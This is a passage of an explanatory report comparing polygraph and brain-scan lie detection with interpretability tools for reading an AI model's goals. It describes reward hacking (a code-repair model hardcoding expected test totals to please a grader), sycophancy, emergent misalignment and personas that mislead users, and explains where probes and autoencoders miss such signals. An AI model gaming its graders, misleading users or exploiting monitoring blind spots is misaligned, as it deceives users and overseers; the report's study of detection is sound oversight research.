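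The assumption about innocent people is the weak step, because an innocent suspect also knows which question could send him to prison. The machine records arousal, which fear of a false accusation also causes. In a debate published as CREST's *The Polygraph*, a critic of the method says that asking O.J. Simpson directly if he murdered his wife would produce a strong reaction whether he was guilty or innocent.

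The same critic prefers the concealed information test, which is meant to detect memory instead of fear. An examiner might ask how the victim died and offer six possible answers. Someone who knows the right answer should react to it most strongly, while an innocent person has a one-in-six chance of doing so, and a one-in-36 chance of doing so on both of two such questions. But the examiner needs a detail that only the culprit would know. An agency screening its staff has no such detail, because it doesn't know whether anyone has committed a crime.

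### What the evidence on accuracy is worth

The most important assessment of the polygraph is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review that the US Department of Energy commissioned from a committee of scientists. The committee found 57 studies good enough to use for estimating accuracy, but judged that most of the relevant studies fell below the standard American science agencies normally require for funding.

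All 57 studies concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes. The National Research Council summarised each with an accuracy index, which is the probability that a randomly chosen liar's chart looks more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1. The median was 0.86 in the laboratory and 0.89 in the seven usable sets of real cases. People often misread these numbers as percentages of correct verdicts. In studies where the test wrongly accused about 10% of truthful people, the share of liars it caught ranged from 43% to 100%.

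The committee concluded that specific-incident tests perform well above chance but far from perfectly, at least on people who haven't been trained to beat them. It thought even this overstated the polygraph's accuracy. Volunteers in a mock crime have little to lose. In real cases, researchers often know who was lying only because somebody confessed, and the test itself may have prompted the confession. Studies of these cases may therefore include guilty suspects who failed and then confessed, which count as successes for the test, but leave out those who passed.

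Screening is harder, and there is less evidence about it. The examiner has to ask broad questions, such as "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?", rather than ask about one theft. An honest employee may wonder whether a careless remark to her husband counts. Screening job applicants is harder still, because the agency is trying to predict spying from past conduct of a different kind, such as drug use. The National Research Council found only one study of real screening that reported usable results. It covered 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport, and its accuracy index of 0.81 was in the bottom quarter of all the studies. In several simulations, examiners who correctly identified a liar couldn't reliably tell which answer was the lie, so an examiner might press a spy about her drinking and be satisfied with what she admits.

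Later reviewers disagree about polygraph accuracy in criminal cases. *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, a 2019 update, found that the quality of research had changed little and that the 2003 conclusions still stood. In *A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test*, Honts, Thurber and Handler (2021) pooled 138 datasets and concluded that the test can be accurate and that laboratory results carry over to real cases. They also acknowledged limits in the field research and problems within the profession that lower accuracy in practice. Handler is affiliated with Converus, a company that sells lie-detection technology, which is a reason to treat the analysis with some caution but not to dismiss it.

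### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The main difficulty in screening is that spies are rare, so this dispute matters less than it seems. The National Research Council imagined screening 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The base rate, or the share of the group with the trait being screened for, is then one in 1,000. The council generously assumed that the polygraph had an accuracy index of 0.90.

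The agency still has to choose how suspicious a polygraph chart must look before the employee fails. If it fails employees over less suspicious charts, it catches more spies but also accuses more innocent people.

| | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
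| Share of those failing who are spies | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |

The false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom a test wrongly flags. At the strict threshold it is 1,598 out of 9,990, or 16%. Because innocent employees far outnumber spies, 16% of them is many more people than 80% of the spies. The agency would have 1,606 suspects, of whom only eight would be spies.

At the lenient threshold, the false positive rate falls to 0.4%, and the test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly. That accuracy is misleading because spies are so rare. An agency that skipped the polygraph and declared everyone loyal would be right 99.9% of the time and catch no spies. Passing the lenient test is also weak evidence of loyalty, since it only lowers the chance that an employee is a spy from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,245.

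Now suppose police give the strict version to 100 suspects in a theft, half of them guilty. It flags 40 guilty people and eight innocent ones, so five out of six people who fail are guilty. The test is as accurate as before and only the base rate has changed, so success in criminal investigations is poor evidence for success in screening.

To catch eight of the ten spies while accusing no more than eight innocent employees, the agency would need a false positive rate of about 0.08%, about 200 times lower than the strict test's. Nobody claims the polygraph comes close. *Testing the Limits of Evidence Based Polygraph Practices* (Nelson, 2016), published in the polygraph profession's own journal, cites an average accuracy of 0.85 for screening tests that cover several issues. If that means the tests correctly classify 85% of spies and 85% of innocent employees, the agency would still accuse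 about 1,500 innocent employees.

Doctors also screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they usually have a better, more expensive test for patients who come up positive. The National Research Council noted that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. Repeating the test might not help much, because someone who is frightened of a false accusation the first time may well be more frightened the second time. The committee advised agencies that insist on polygraph screening to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. Properly investigating all 1,606 people who failed would take an enormous amount of work, and it would not cover the two spies who passed.

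### The tests that Ames passed

All these figures assume that the spies do nothing to beat the test. According to the National Research Council, people can deliberately alter every bodily response that a polygraph measures, and there is enough research to worry that they can learn to beat the test this way. Serious spies have the strongest reason to learn, and their intelligence services can teach them.

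Aldrich Ames passed CIA polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991 while he was selling secrets to Moscow, apparently with little training. In 1986 he reacted to a question about whether a foreign service had approached him, but the examiner accepted an innocent explanation. In 1991 he passed only after a second session a few days later. Ames later said he had asked the KGB for help and was told to sleep well, stay calm and be friendly to the examiner. Ana Montes passed a polygraph in 1994, nine years into her work for Cuba. The FBI never gave a polygraph to Robert Hanssen, who also spied for Moscow.

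Ames's results would not be surprising even if the polygraph worked as well as the committee's example assumed. If the two tests were independent, a spy would pass both about 4% of the time at the strict threshold and 64% of the time at the lenient one. The harm came partly from how much weight people gave the results, which they took as a reason to worry less about an officer with an expensive house and a Jaguar.

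### Deterrence, confessions and the Department of Energy

Agencies reasonably reply that a polygraph can be useful without being accurate. Employees who expect a test may be less willing to take documents home, and some unsuitable people may never apply. Others confess during the test. In 1983 a congressional research office found that security officials at the National Security Agency cared more about these admissions than about the test results, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. The CIA has also said that classified research supports the polygraph's accuracy, but outsiders can't read that research to assess it.

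The National Research Council accepted that screening probably has some of these benefits, but pointed out that they depend on people believing in the machine. It knew of no evidence that people confess more readily when tested with a working polygraph than with an inert box they think is one. An agency that wants this effect has an incentive to encourage faith in the test, and its own security staff may come to share that faith and relax other precautions. Deterrence is also likely to work better on people who are careless or tempted than on a spy whose handler has told him not to worry about the test.

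The Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, began screening about 800 employees with lie detectors in 1999, after intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets. Congress then expanded the programme so far that more than 20,000 people could eventually have faced a test. Many of the laboratories' scientists objected to the technique, which has weak scientific foundations.

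In 2003 the committee reported that polygraph screening was too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on, but the department at first proposed keeping its programme. Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham argued that this was consistent with the committee's advice because a failed test only triggered further investigation. Senators from both parties criticised the decision, and within months his deputy was recommending a much smaller programme. A rule issued in 2006 ended screening without a specific cause, though being picked for a random evaluation counted as one. The rule also cut the number of people the department expected to test to between 2,000 and 2,500. The Congressional Research Service reported that under the new policy nobody should lose access to secrets solely because of a polygraph result.

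Other agencies kept screening, and in 2025 some began using polygraphs for new purposes. The Department of Homeland Security tested employees to find people who had leaked to reporters. The FBI reportedly asked some senior staff during polygraph tests whether they had said anything negative about its director, Kash Patel. Criticizing the boss is much more common than espionage, so false positives will make up a smaller share of the failures on this question than on one about spying. But a truthful yes would reveal the employee's opinion of Patel and very little about whether they could be trusted with secrets.

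### Looking at the brain instead

If the polygraph's problem is that it measures fear, measuring brain activity might detect lies more directly. In 2003, the National Research Council thought this approach had good potential in theory, but that the research was at a very early stage. Most later interest was in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a rough guide to which parts of the brain are more active.

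In 2005 Andrew Kozel and colleagues had volunteers take a ring or a watch from a drawer and then deny in the scanner that they had taken anything. The researchers developed their method on one group, then tried it on 31 new people and correctly identified the stolen object for 90% of them. But they already knew that every volunteer had taken one of the two objects and was lying about it. In 2009 Kozel's team tried a mock sabotage in which some volunteers had done nothing wrong. The scans flagged all nine guilty volunteers with usable data, but also 10 of the 15 innocent ones, a false positive rate that would make the method useless for screening.

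People can also defeat the scanner without much effort. Giorgio Ganis and colleagues reported in 2011 that they could identify every volunteer who was concealing a date of birth, as long as the volunteers cooperated. After the researchers taught them to make tiny finger and toe movements when certain irrelevant dates appeared, accuracy fell to 33%. Someone who refuses to cooperate can ruin the scan by moving their head.

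An American court considered lie detection by brain scan in *United States v. Semrau*, where the defendant's intent was in dispute. Prosecutors accused Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, of defrauding Medicare and other health insurers through false billing. His lawyers hired a company called Cephos to scan his brain while he denied that he had meant to cheat anyone. One scan indicated that he was truthful about the billing codes, but another, about a second set of charges, indicated deception. Cephos's chief executive, Steven Laken, attributed that result to tiredness and repeated the scan, which then indicated that Semrau was telling the truth.

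The trial court refused to let the jury hear the evidence, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision and Semrau's conviction in 2012. The courts found that nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory and that scientists did not generally accept it for this purpose. Semrau was in his sixties, older than the people in the studies, and was answering questions about things he had done years earlier. His lawyers had also arranged the scans without telling the prosecution, so he risked nothing if he failed. Laken conceded that the scans could only indicate whether Semrau was being truthful overall, not whether he had answered any particular question truthfully, including whether he had meant to commit fraud.

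## Does an AI system have motives that could be found inside it?

The investigator who interviewed Ana Montes failed to discover her motives, but he could assume that she had some, which nobody can assume about a language model. Looking for a goal in a model's weights and activations first requires some idea of what a goal is, and philosophers disagree about that even for people.

### Three views of what a goal is

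On one view, a system has a goal if it contains a representation of an outcome that drives it towards that outcome. David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the thermostat as a very simple example. One of its states represents the current temperature, say 60 degrees, and another represents the target of 70. If this view is right, an inspector can hope to find a pattern of activations in an AI model that represents an outcome and pushes the model's choices towards it.

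A goal could also be a stable pattern of dispositions. The system keeps acting in ways that bring about an outcome, and it finds another route when the usual one is blocked. No part of it has to represent the outcome explicitly. Daniel Dennett told of a chess-program designer who complained that a rival program thought it should get its queen out early, although no line of its code specified this. The tendency was real, but it came from many rules working together. An inspector who holds this view wouldn't expect to find the goal in one place. She could still look for the mechanisms that produce the tendency, and run the model in thousands of situations to see how far the tendency extends.

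Dennett held that a goal is part of the interpretation that best predicts a system's behaviour. To take what he called the intentional stance is to treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. On this view, if the predictions are good, the system has those goals in the only sense there is, and looking inside a model is just a way to predict it better. If "wants to help" and "wants approval" predicted everything the model would ever do equally well, there would be no further fact about which goal it really had. The loyal officer and the waiting spy do have different goals, because they would act differently once they had the valuable file.

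These views grew partly out of a project that philosophers in the 1970s called radical interpretation. Donald Davidson's interpreter had to work out a person's beliefs and desires from behaviour alone, which is roughly what a clearance adjudicator does. David Lewis imagined having every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to "solve for the rest". Lewis didn't think this was a real-life task, since nobody has all those facts about anyone. Chalmers points out that somebody does have nearly all of them about an AI system. But there is no complete theory of how to get from those facts to the system's goals.

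A principal doesn't need to settle the philosophical dispute, because she mainly wants to know what her delegate will do in new circumstances. A reliable disposition matters to her even if nobody can find where it is stored. A stored representation would be most useful if it revealed how the model would behave in a situation nobody can set up as a test.

### Representing something and wanting it

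Finding that a model represents a concept is much easier than finding that it wants something. If an inspector sees that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even finding a whole sentence isn't enough to show what the model wants. A model that reviews loan applications might represent the sentence "members of this group are often refused loans" because it believes the sentence, is supposing it for the sake of argument, or aims to make it true.

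Philosophers call belief, desire and supposition propositional attitudes, meaning attitudes to something a sentence could express. Propositional interpretability is Chalmers's term for explaining a system in terms of these attitudes. He contrasts it with conceptual interpretability, which finds only the concepts the system uses. His long-term target is a "thought log". For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself. He expects developing such a log to take decades.

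Most current tools are better suited to finding concepts than motives. A sparse autoencoder, for instance, breaks a model's activations into many components that researchers then try to label. In 2024 Anthropic used one on a Claude model and found a component for the Golden Gate Bridge and another, which it labelled sycophancy, that is active when the model flatters people. As Chalmers notes, that doesn't show that the model has flattery as a goal, or even that it has the concept of flattery, since people can be sycophantic without either.

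Researchers have had more success finding something like belief. One team trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that each learn to detect one property from a model's activations. The probes identified which squares held black or white tiles. When the researchers altered the activations so that a black tile registered as white, the network's moves suited the altered board.

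That method needs known correct answers to check against. In Othello the board provides them, but nothing comparable exists for a model's goals. An inspector who already had a list of cases labelled "this model wants X" would have little need for the probe. Researchers can get around this by planting a goal in a model themselves, but then they are testing the tool on a goal they already know about.

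Chalmers distinguishes attitudes that are active at a given moment, which in a neural network would be in the activations, from dormant ones, which would be in the weights. A person who is asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, and a goal could likewise stay dormant through every run that an inspector records.

Some philosophers would object that a machine without a mind can't want anything. Chalmers suggests avoiding that argument by using a less demanding notion of a goal, one that applies even to thermostats. A motive, in the sense of an aim, requires only a goal of this kind.

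### Four tests for a claim to have found a goal

Developers might train a model to repair software, using an automatic grader that scores each repair by running the program on three sample invoices. The model could end up aiming to help the user or aiming to get a high score from the grader. Usually the two aims lead to the same code, as with Kant's two shopkeepers. They lead to different code when the bug is hard to fix and the model could instead write the three expected totals into the program, which would then pass the tests but fail on all other invoices.

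An inspector who claims to have found the motive "please the grader" inside this model should be able to decode it. She could collect repairs that the grader would approve but the user would hate, and repairs that the user would like but the grader would reject, then train a probe to predict the grader's verdict from the model's activations. If the probe works, the model carries information about what the grader will like. That is weak evidence of a motive on its own, because an honest employee can also know what her boss praises.

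Changing the representation should also change the model's behaviour. Researchers can test this by altering activations during a run, which is called steering. If the inspector turns down the signal for the grader's approval and the model stops faking the totals and fixes the bug, that signal was probably causing the faking. She should also try random changes of the same size, because a large enough change of any kind can disrupt almost any behaviour.

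The claim also has to hold across contexts. The same signal should affect what the model does when it drafts a letter or answers a medical question, at least when there are signs that its output is being scored. If the signal matters only for code with sample invoices, the inspector has found a shortcut for one kind of task.

Finally, the claim should predict what the model will do in new cases. The inspector might forecast that if the grader reads only the model's summary, the model will polish the summary and neglect the repair. She should write this down before running the test. Her forecast also has to be more accurate than that of a colleague who has only watched the model's behaviour, since otherwise looking inside the model added nothing.

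Even if a goal passes all four tests, a different goal could predict most of the same behaviour. "Please the grader" and "produce work that looks finished" are one such pair, and the inspector will tell them apart only if she thinks of a case where their predictions differ.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) tested a claim of this kind in a similar way in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They repeatedly had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between two tasks from a pool of 6,000, which ranged from maths problems to harmful requests. They used these choices to score how much each model favoured each task, then trained a probe to predict the scores from the model's activations.

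The probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with the real scores at 0.87 on Gemma and 0.94 on Qwen, where 1 would be perfect. They were nearly as accurate on topics the researchers had left out of training, and more accurate than those of a probe that had only a description of each task's content. When the researchers told a model that it adored cheese, the probe's ratings of cheese-related tasks moved almost exactly in line with the model's choices. In steering tests on Gemma, the researchers could move the chance that the model chose the first of two tasks from about 1% to about 99% by pushing that task up and the other down. A random push of the same size had no effect.

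This is impressive, but the same steering did not work on Qwen, the larger model, and several different patterns in the activations predicted the choices, so this one isn't the single representation of a model's preferences. The probe also measures how strongly a model favours a task, but not why. A model might favour a repair because it helps the user or because it pleases the grader, and the score would be high either way. If the model chose strategically during the measurements, the probe would have learned the wrong preferences from those choices.

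### If the motives belong to a character

Gilg and colleagues also told Gemma to act as an evil character. The probe had rated harmless tasks about 4.5 points above harmful ones when Gemma played its ordinary helpful character, but it rated the harmful ones about 1.2 points higher when Gemma played the evil one. The pattern seems to track what the character Gemma is playing would consider good.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, the Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that AI assistants in general work this way. To predict the next words of a story about two colleagues who want the same job, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Developers then train it further to answer as one of them, a helpful persona called the Assistant. On this account, the model itself is a bit like a novel, which doesn't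 want anything, and the Assistant is like one of its characters. It makes sense to ask what the Assistant wants, and the answer helps predict what it will do.

The theory explains some otherwise strange results. Researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code when users hadn't asked for them, and the models also began to express a wish to harm humans. Marks and colleagues explain that the training made the Assistant more like the sort of person who would insert such flaws. The wider change did not appear when the requests in the training data explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because writing bad code on request is not a sign of bad character. Another team found a component in GPT-4o that strongly controlled this kind of change and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

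If the theory is right, inspection would be easier, because dangerous motives would be familiar ones such as ambition or resentment, and researchers could study how a model represents them when it processes ordinary writing about people. But Marks and colleagues warn that current tools may work best on the parts of a model that come from human text, which would make the theory look better supported than it is.

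It also means that an inspector has to ask which persona she is vetting. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) counts a character as a persona only if it has a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that people can recognise later. Such a profile is enough for a persona to have motives in the sense a principal cares about. But emotional conversations, among other things, can move a model away from its usual Assistant character. Gilg and colleagues point out that a probe trained to detect deception in one persona may miss it in another. In their tests, a probe trained on Qwen's ordinary Assistant was useless on a version that further training had turned into a sadist, and a probe trained on the sadist was useless on the Assistant.

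Marks and colleagues themselves raise a more serious objection, which is that a system could pursue a goal that none of its characters has. If a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking, the model might learn to pick whichever character holds each user's attention, flattering one person and quarrelling with another. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even though neither character cares about it. In another of their examples, a model plays Alice, who knows about the 2024 Olympics, but switches to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020, when someone asks about them. Bob truthfully says he knows nothing about them. An inspector who could read both characters perfectly would find that neither was lying, even though the user had been misled.

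The most extreme view is that the model is an alien agent wearing the Assistant as a mask. Gilg and colleagues looked for a common set of preferences underneath the personas they tested and found no clear sign of one. In an experiment with an earlier Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, researchers wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to decide between a task the model liked and one it disliked, and had the model finish the user's sentence. In one version, 88% of the model's completions had the coin land on the side for the task it liked, and 1% had it land on the other side. Before its Assistant training, the same model wrote the two outcomes about equally often across such tests. The Assistant's preferences had affected text written in the user's voice. Marks and colleagues say the mask theory can explain this, but so can the theory that the Assistant's traits carry over into everything else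 the model writes.

The theory may also become less accurate as developers make more use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for solving problems rather than for imitating text. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that to become smarter than any human this way, a model must build new machinery that no character in its training text had, and that this machinery needn't share the character's values. One commenter replied that machinery for solving maths problems mostly makes a model better at whatever task it receives, so the model's motives would still come from the character. Marks and colleagues had not noticed the theory becoming less accurate during 2025, when reinforcement learning grew a great deal, but this was only an impression, and they accept that it could happen.

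### What people and models know about their own reasons

An inspector could also ask the model what it is aiming for, and people's answers to such questions are a useful comparison. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers tended to pick the rightmost pair, but they said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. Psychologists call a sincere but made-up explanation confabulation. *Stranger than Fiction* suggests that the shoppers may not all have been doing the same thing. The pair's position may have made it look brighter to some of them, who then gave their real reason for choosing it. Others may have heard the question as a request to justify themselves.

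In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons. In the original experiment, people pointed out only 13% of the swaps at the time, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* recounts that some people praised features that only the face they had rejected had. Other teams have found the effect in consumer and moral choices. But newer measurements of people's pupils and behaviour suggest that they detect some swaps without saying so.

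People do have some insight into their own minds, though. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people are often wrong about why they did something, but know their own feelings and plans better than an observer does. *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* says many sceptics forget this distinction. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* reports that the weights people said they gave to each feature of the options correlated with the weights that best fitted their choices, with average correlations of 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of people also described their method of choosing entirely correctly. An honest official can probably say a fair amount about what she is trying to do, and less about what made her favour one applicant over another.

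Researchers can test a model's introspection in a way they can't test a person's, by changing its activations and checking whether it reports the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the pattern for a concept to the activations of Claude models and asked whether they detected anything unusual. The models sometimes reported the change correctly, but not consistently, and Lindsey accepts that some apparent introspection in today's models is confabulation.

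Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results show a model examining its own states, because it might detect only that something is odd. They added a condition in which they used the prompt to push the model towards a concept and did not alter its activations directly. Four open models often still reported tampering, even after they were told the difference between prompting and tampering. The researchers couldn't run the test on the Claude models from the original experiment, so their results weaken Lindsey's conclusion but don't refute it.

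Other evidence is also mixed. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so better than another model with the same information. In another, models' judgments about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than those of other models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that any ability to introspect is "narrow, unreliable, and dependent on the experimental setup". *Don't Ask* (2026) reports that when models rate their own emotional states on a scale, the ratings do draw on those states, but the question also changes them.

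Looking inside a model might help an inspector decide when to believe its account of itself. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) identifies internal components that affect whether a model reports tampering and where it says the tampering occurred. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), which is closer to the question of motives, trained models to make decisions for fictitious characters with hidden preferences. With enough training, some models could accurately describe those preferences without having been taught to. In those models, the parts that mattered for deciding overlapped more with the parts that mattered for describing than they did in models whose descriptions were wrong. An inspector could in principle check for this overlap without understanding what either set of parts does. So far the evidence comes from simple preferences that the models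 had no reason to hide.

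## How do interpretability tools read a model's internal state?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, often several thousand numbers long. This report calls the list for one token at one layer an "activation", and most interpretability tools take one activation as input. Activations in the first layers encode little more than the token itself, and those in the last layers mostly encode the word the model is about to write. The intermediate results of the model's computation tend to appear in the layers between, so an inspector who picks the wrong layer or token can miss them.

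Most of the tools also assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers whose strength varies from one activation to another. This assumption works surprisingly often, but a model could store some information in other ways.

### Linear probes

Researchers use a linear probe to answer one yes-or-no question, such as whether a text is in French. They multiply each number in the activation by a weight, add up the results and compare the total with a threshold:

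score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + …

The a's are the numbers in the activation and the w's are the probe's weights. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, and the probe had weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a threshold of 1. An activation of (1, 0.5, 2) scores 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, so the probe classifies the text as French. An activation of (0.2, 1, 0.4) scores 0.4 − 1 + 0.2 = −0.4, which is below the threshold.

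To find the weights, researchers collect activations from texts labelled as French or not and let an algorithm adjust the weights until the scores separate the two groups. They can also subtract the average activation for the other texts from the average for the French texts and use the difference as the weights.

A probe's reliability depends on the labeled examples used to train it. If every French text in the training set was a recipe, a probe meant to detect French may have learned to detect cooking instead, and the inspector would need to test it on French contracts and English recipes to find out. A probe also can't reveal a property that nobody thought to look for.

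Probes can also go out of date when a model is trained further. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of further training, although the information was still in the activations. A fairly simple correction, calculated from matching activations before and after the extra training, restored the probes in all nine cases. A company that keeps updating its AI delegate would have to keep recalibrating its probes.

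### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is more useful to an inspector who doesn't know what to look for. Its first half, the encoder, is in effect a bank of thousands of probes, except that nobody has decided what any of them should detect. Each one calculates a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and, in the basic design, outputs zero if the total is negative. The outputs, z₁, z₂ and so on, are the strengths of the autoencoder's components. Each component also has a direction, d, which the second half uses to rebuild the activation:

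rebuilt activation = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training adjusts both halves to make the following total as small as possible:

squared reconstruction error + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The second term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use small amounts of thousands of components, and nobody could make sense of the result.

The penalty makes the autoencoder leave part of the activation unexplained. Suppose λ is 1, the activation is (2.5, 1.5, 0.3), and each of three components affects a different one of the numbers. The best strengths are 2, 1 and 0. Switching on the third component at 0.3 would reduce the squared error by 0.09 but add 0.3 to the penalty, so the autoencoder leaves it off. The rebuilt activation is (2, 1, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0.5, 0.5, 0.3). If the weak third signal was about misleading the user, the inspector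 will never see it. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest components, but they also leave a remainder.

The components have no names, so a person or another AI model looks at the passages that activate a component most strongly and proposes a label, such as "legal language". The label is a guess about what those passages have in common, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that performs well can fail when the data change. A concept that was rare in the autoencoder's training text may have no component.

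The unexplained remainder can matter even for simple behaviour. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an attempt to change which verb a model preferred by copying the strengths of five components from a prompt that favoured a different verb. The edit left the remainder unchanged. With standard autoencoders, it changed the preferred verb in none of the 512 test cases in GPT-2 and none of the 264 in Pythia-160M, both very small models by current standards. With two modified versions, it did so in about 9% and 7% of the GPT-2 cases. The information about the verb may have been in the remainder or spread across more than five components.

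### Activation oracles

Probes produce a score, and sparse autoencoders produce a list of labelled components. Neither output can convey a thought like "the user wants me to hide this from her manager". Since 2024, researchers have trained language models to describe activations in words.

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and a question in English, and writes an answer. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from copies of the model under inspection. They prompt the oracle with the question and some placeholder tokens. They then add the activations they want to read at the placeholders' positions, just after the oracle's second layer, scaled to match the size of the oracle's own activations there.

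The oracles' training set had about a million examples of three kinds. The oracle had to answer questions about the instructions a model had been given, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or predict the words just before or after the ones whose activations it received. Training took only ten hours on one high-end chip for a model with eight billion parameters.

The oracle might only recover the text that the model was reading and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. An inspector would then learn nothing she couldn't have learned by reading the text herself. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by training models on made-up biographies of 100 people, then giving them only "My name is" and one of the names. They asked the oracle about details that weren't in the prompt, such as the person's favourite food. The oracles could recover some of this information, but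 not reliably. Those for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained oracle, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time.

Activation oracles also give no warning when they are guessing. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles often answer wrongly because they were not trained to express uncertainty. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to text inversion, and notes that an oracle is a capable language model that can sometimes answer from the question alone. The forum post *Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports that 49.4% of answers in its tests were generic. When asked what a model was uncertain about, the oracle often replied that the model was uncertain about its calculations, an answer that would fit most maths problems. *Building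 Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes partial remedies, including better conversational training data and activations from several layers at once.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Anthropic researchers published a method that doesn't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models, both copies of the one under inspection. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it, usually a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, which has only the first part of the model's layers, reads that description and nothing else, and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards the pair for getting close:

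loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the activation (a list of numbers), V(h) is the verbalizer's description of it, and R turns the description back into an activation. The double bars denote the distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The idea is that a description has to contain a lot of what was in the activation if R can rebuild the activation from it.

The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be in readable English. When the researchers started from plain copies of the model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, and some early runs ended in garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. So they first trained the pair on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The descriptions start out resembling one model's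 idea of what another might be thinking, and some of that resemblance may remain after further training.

The scale runs from 0, for always guessing the average activation, to 1, for perfect reconstruction. The pairs typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after this first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end, so even the best descriptions still leave something out.

The descriptions can still be informative. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as though the model had concluded that the user was really a Russian speaker. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They eventually found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. It is hard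 to see what question they could have asked an activation oracle to discover this.

Independent tests are fairly encouraging too. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, added and subtracted activations, as in the analogy "king minus man plus woman". The descriptions mostly named the right target and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to judge an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age and the period of an old book. For almost every wording of the question, the model did better when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself. The model apparently contained information that it couldn't report when asked directly.

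### Why a good reconstruction can contain false statements

In one test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, a model read a passage about Korean historical records, and the verbalizer's description mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle that the passage didn't name. Training didn't particularly discourage this error, because the loss measures the distance between the original activation and the reconstructed one. If the reconstructor produces nearly the same activation with or without the chronicle's name, including it barely affects the loss. The false detail may even reduce the loss, because the name strongly suggests Korean history, the passage's subject.

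Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that could help a reader tell true claims from false ones. They had another model extract the factual claims from descriptions of ordinary text and check them against the text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. A claim that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true than one that appeared once. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one, but this is weak evidence about any single claim. The rate of false claims was substantial and hardly changed during training.

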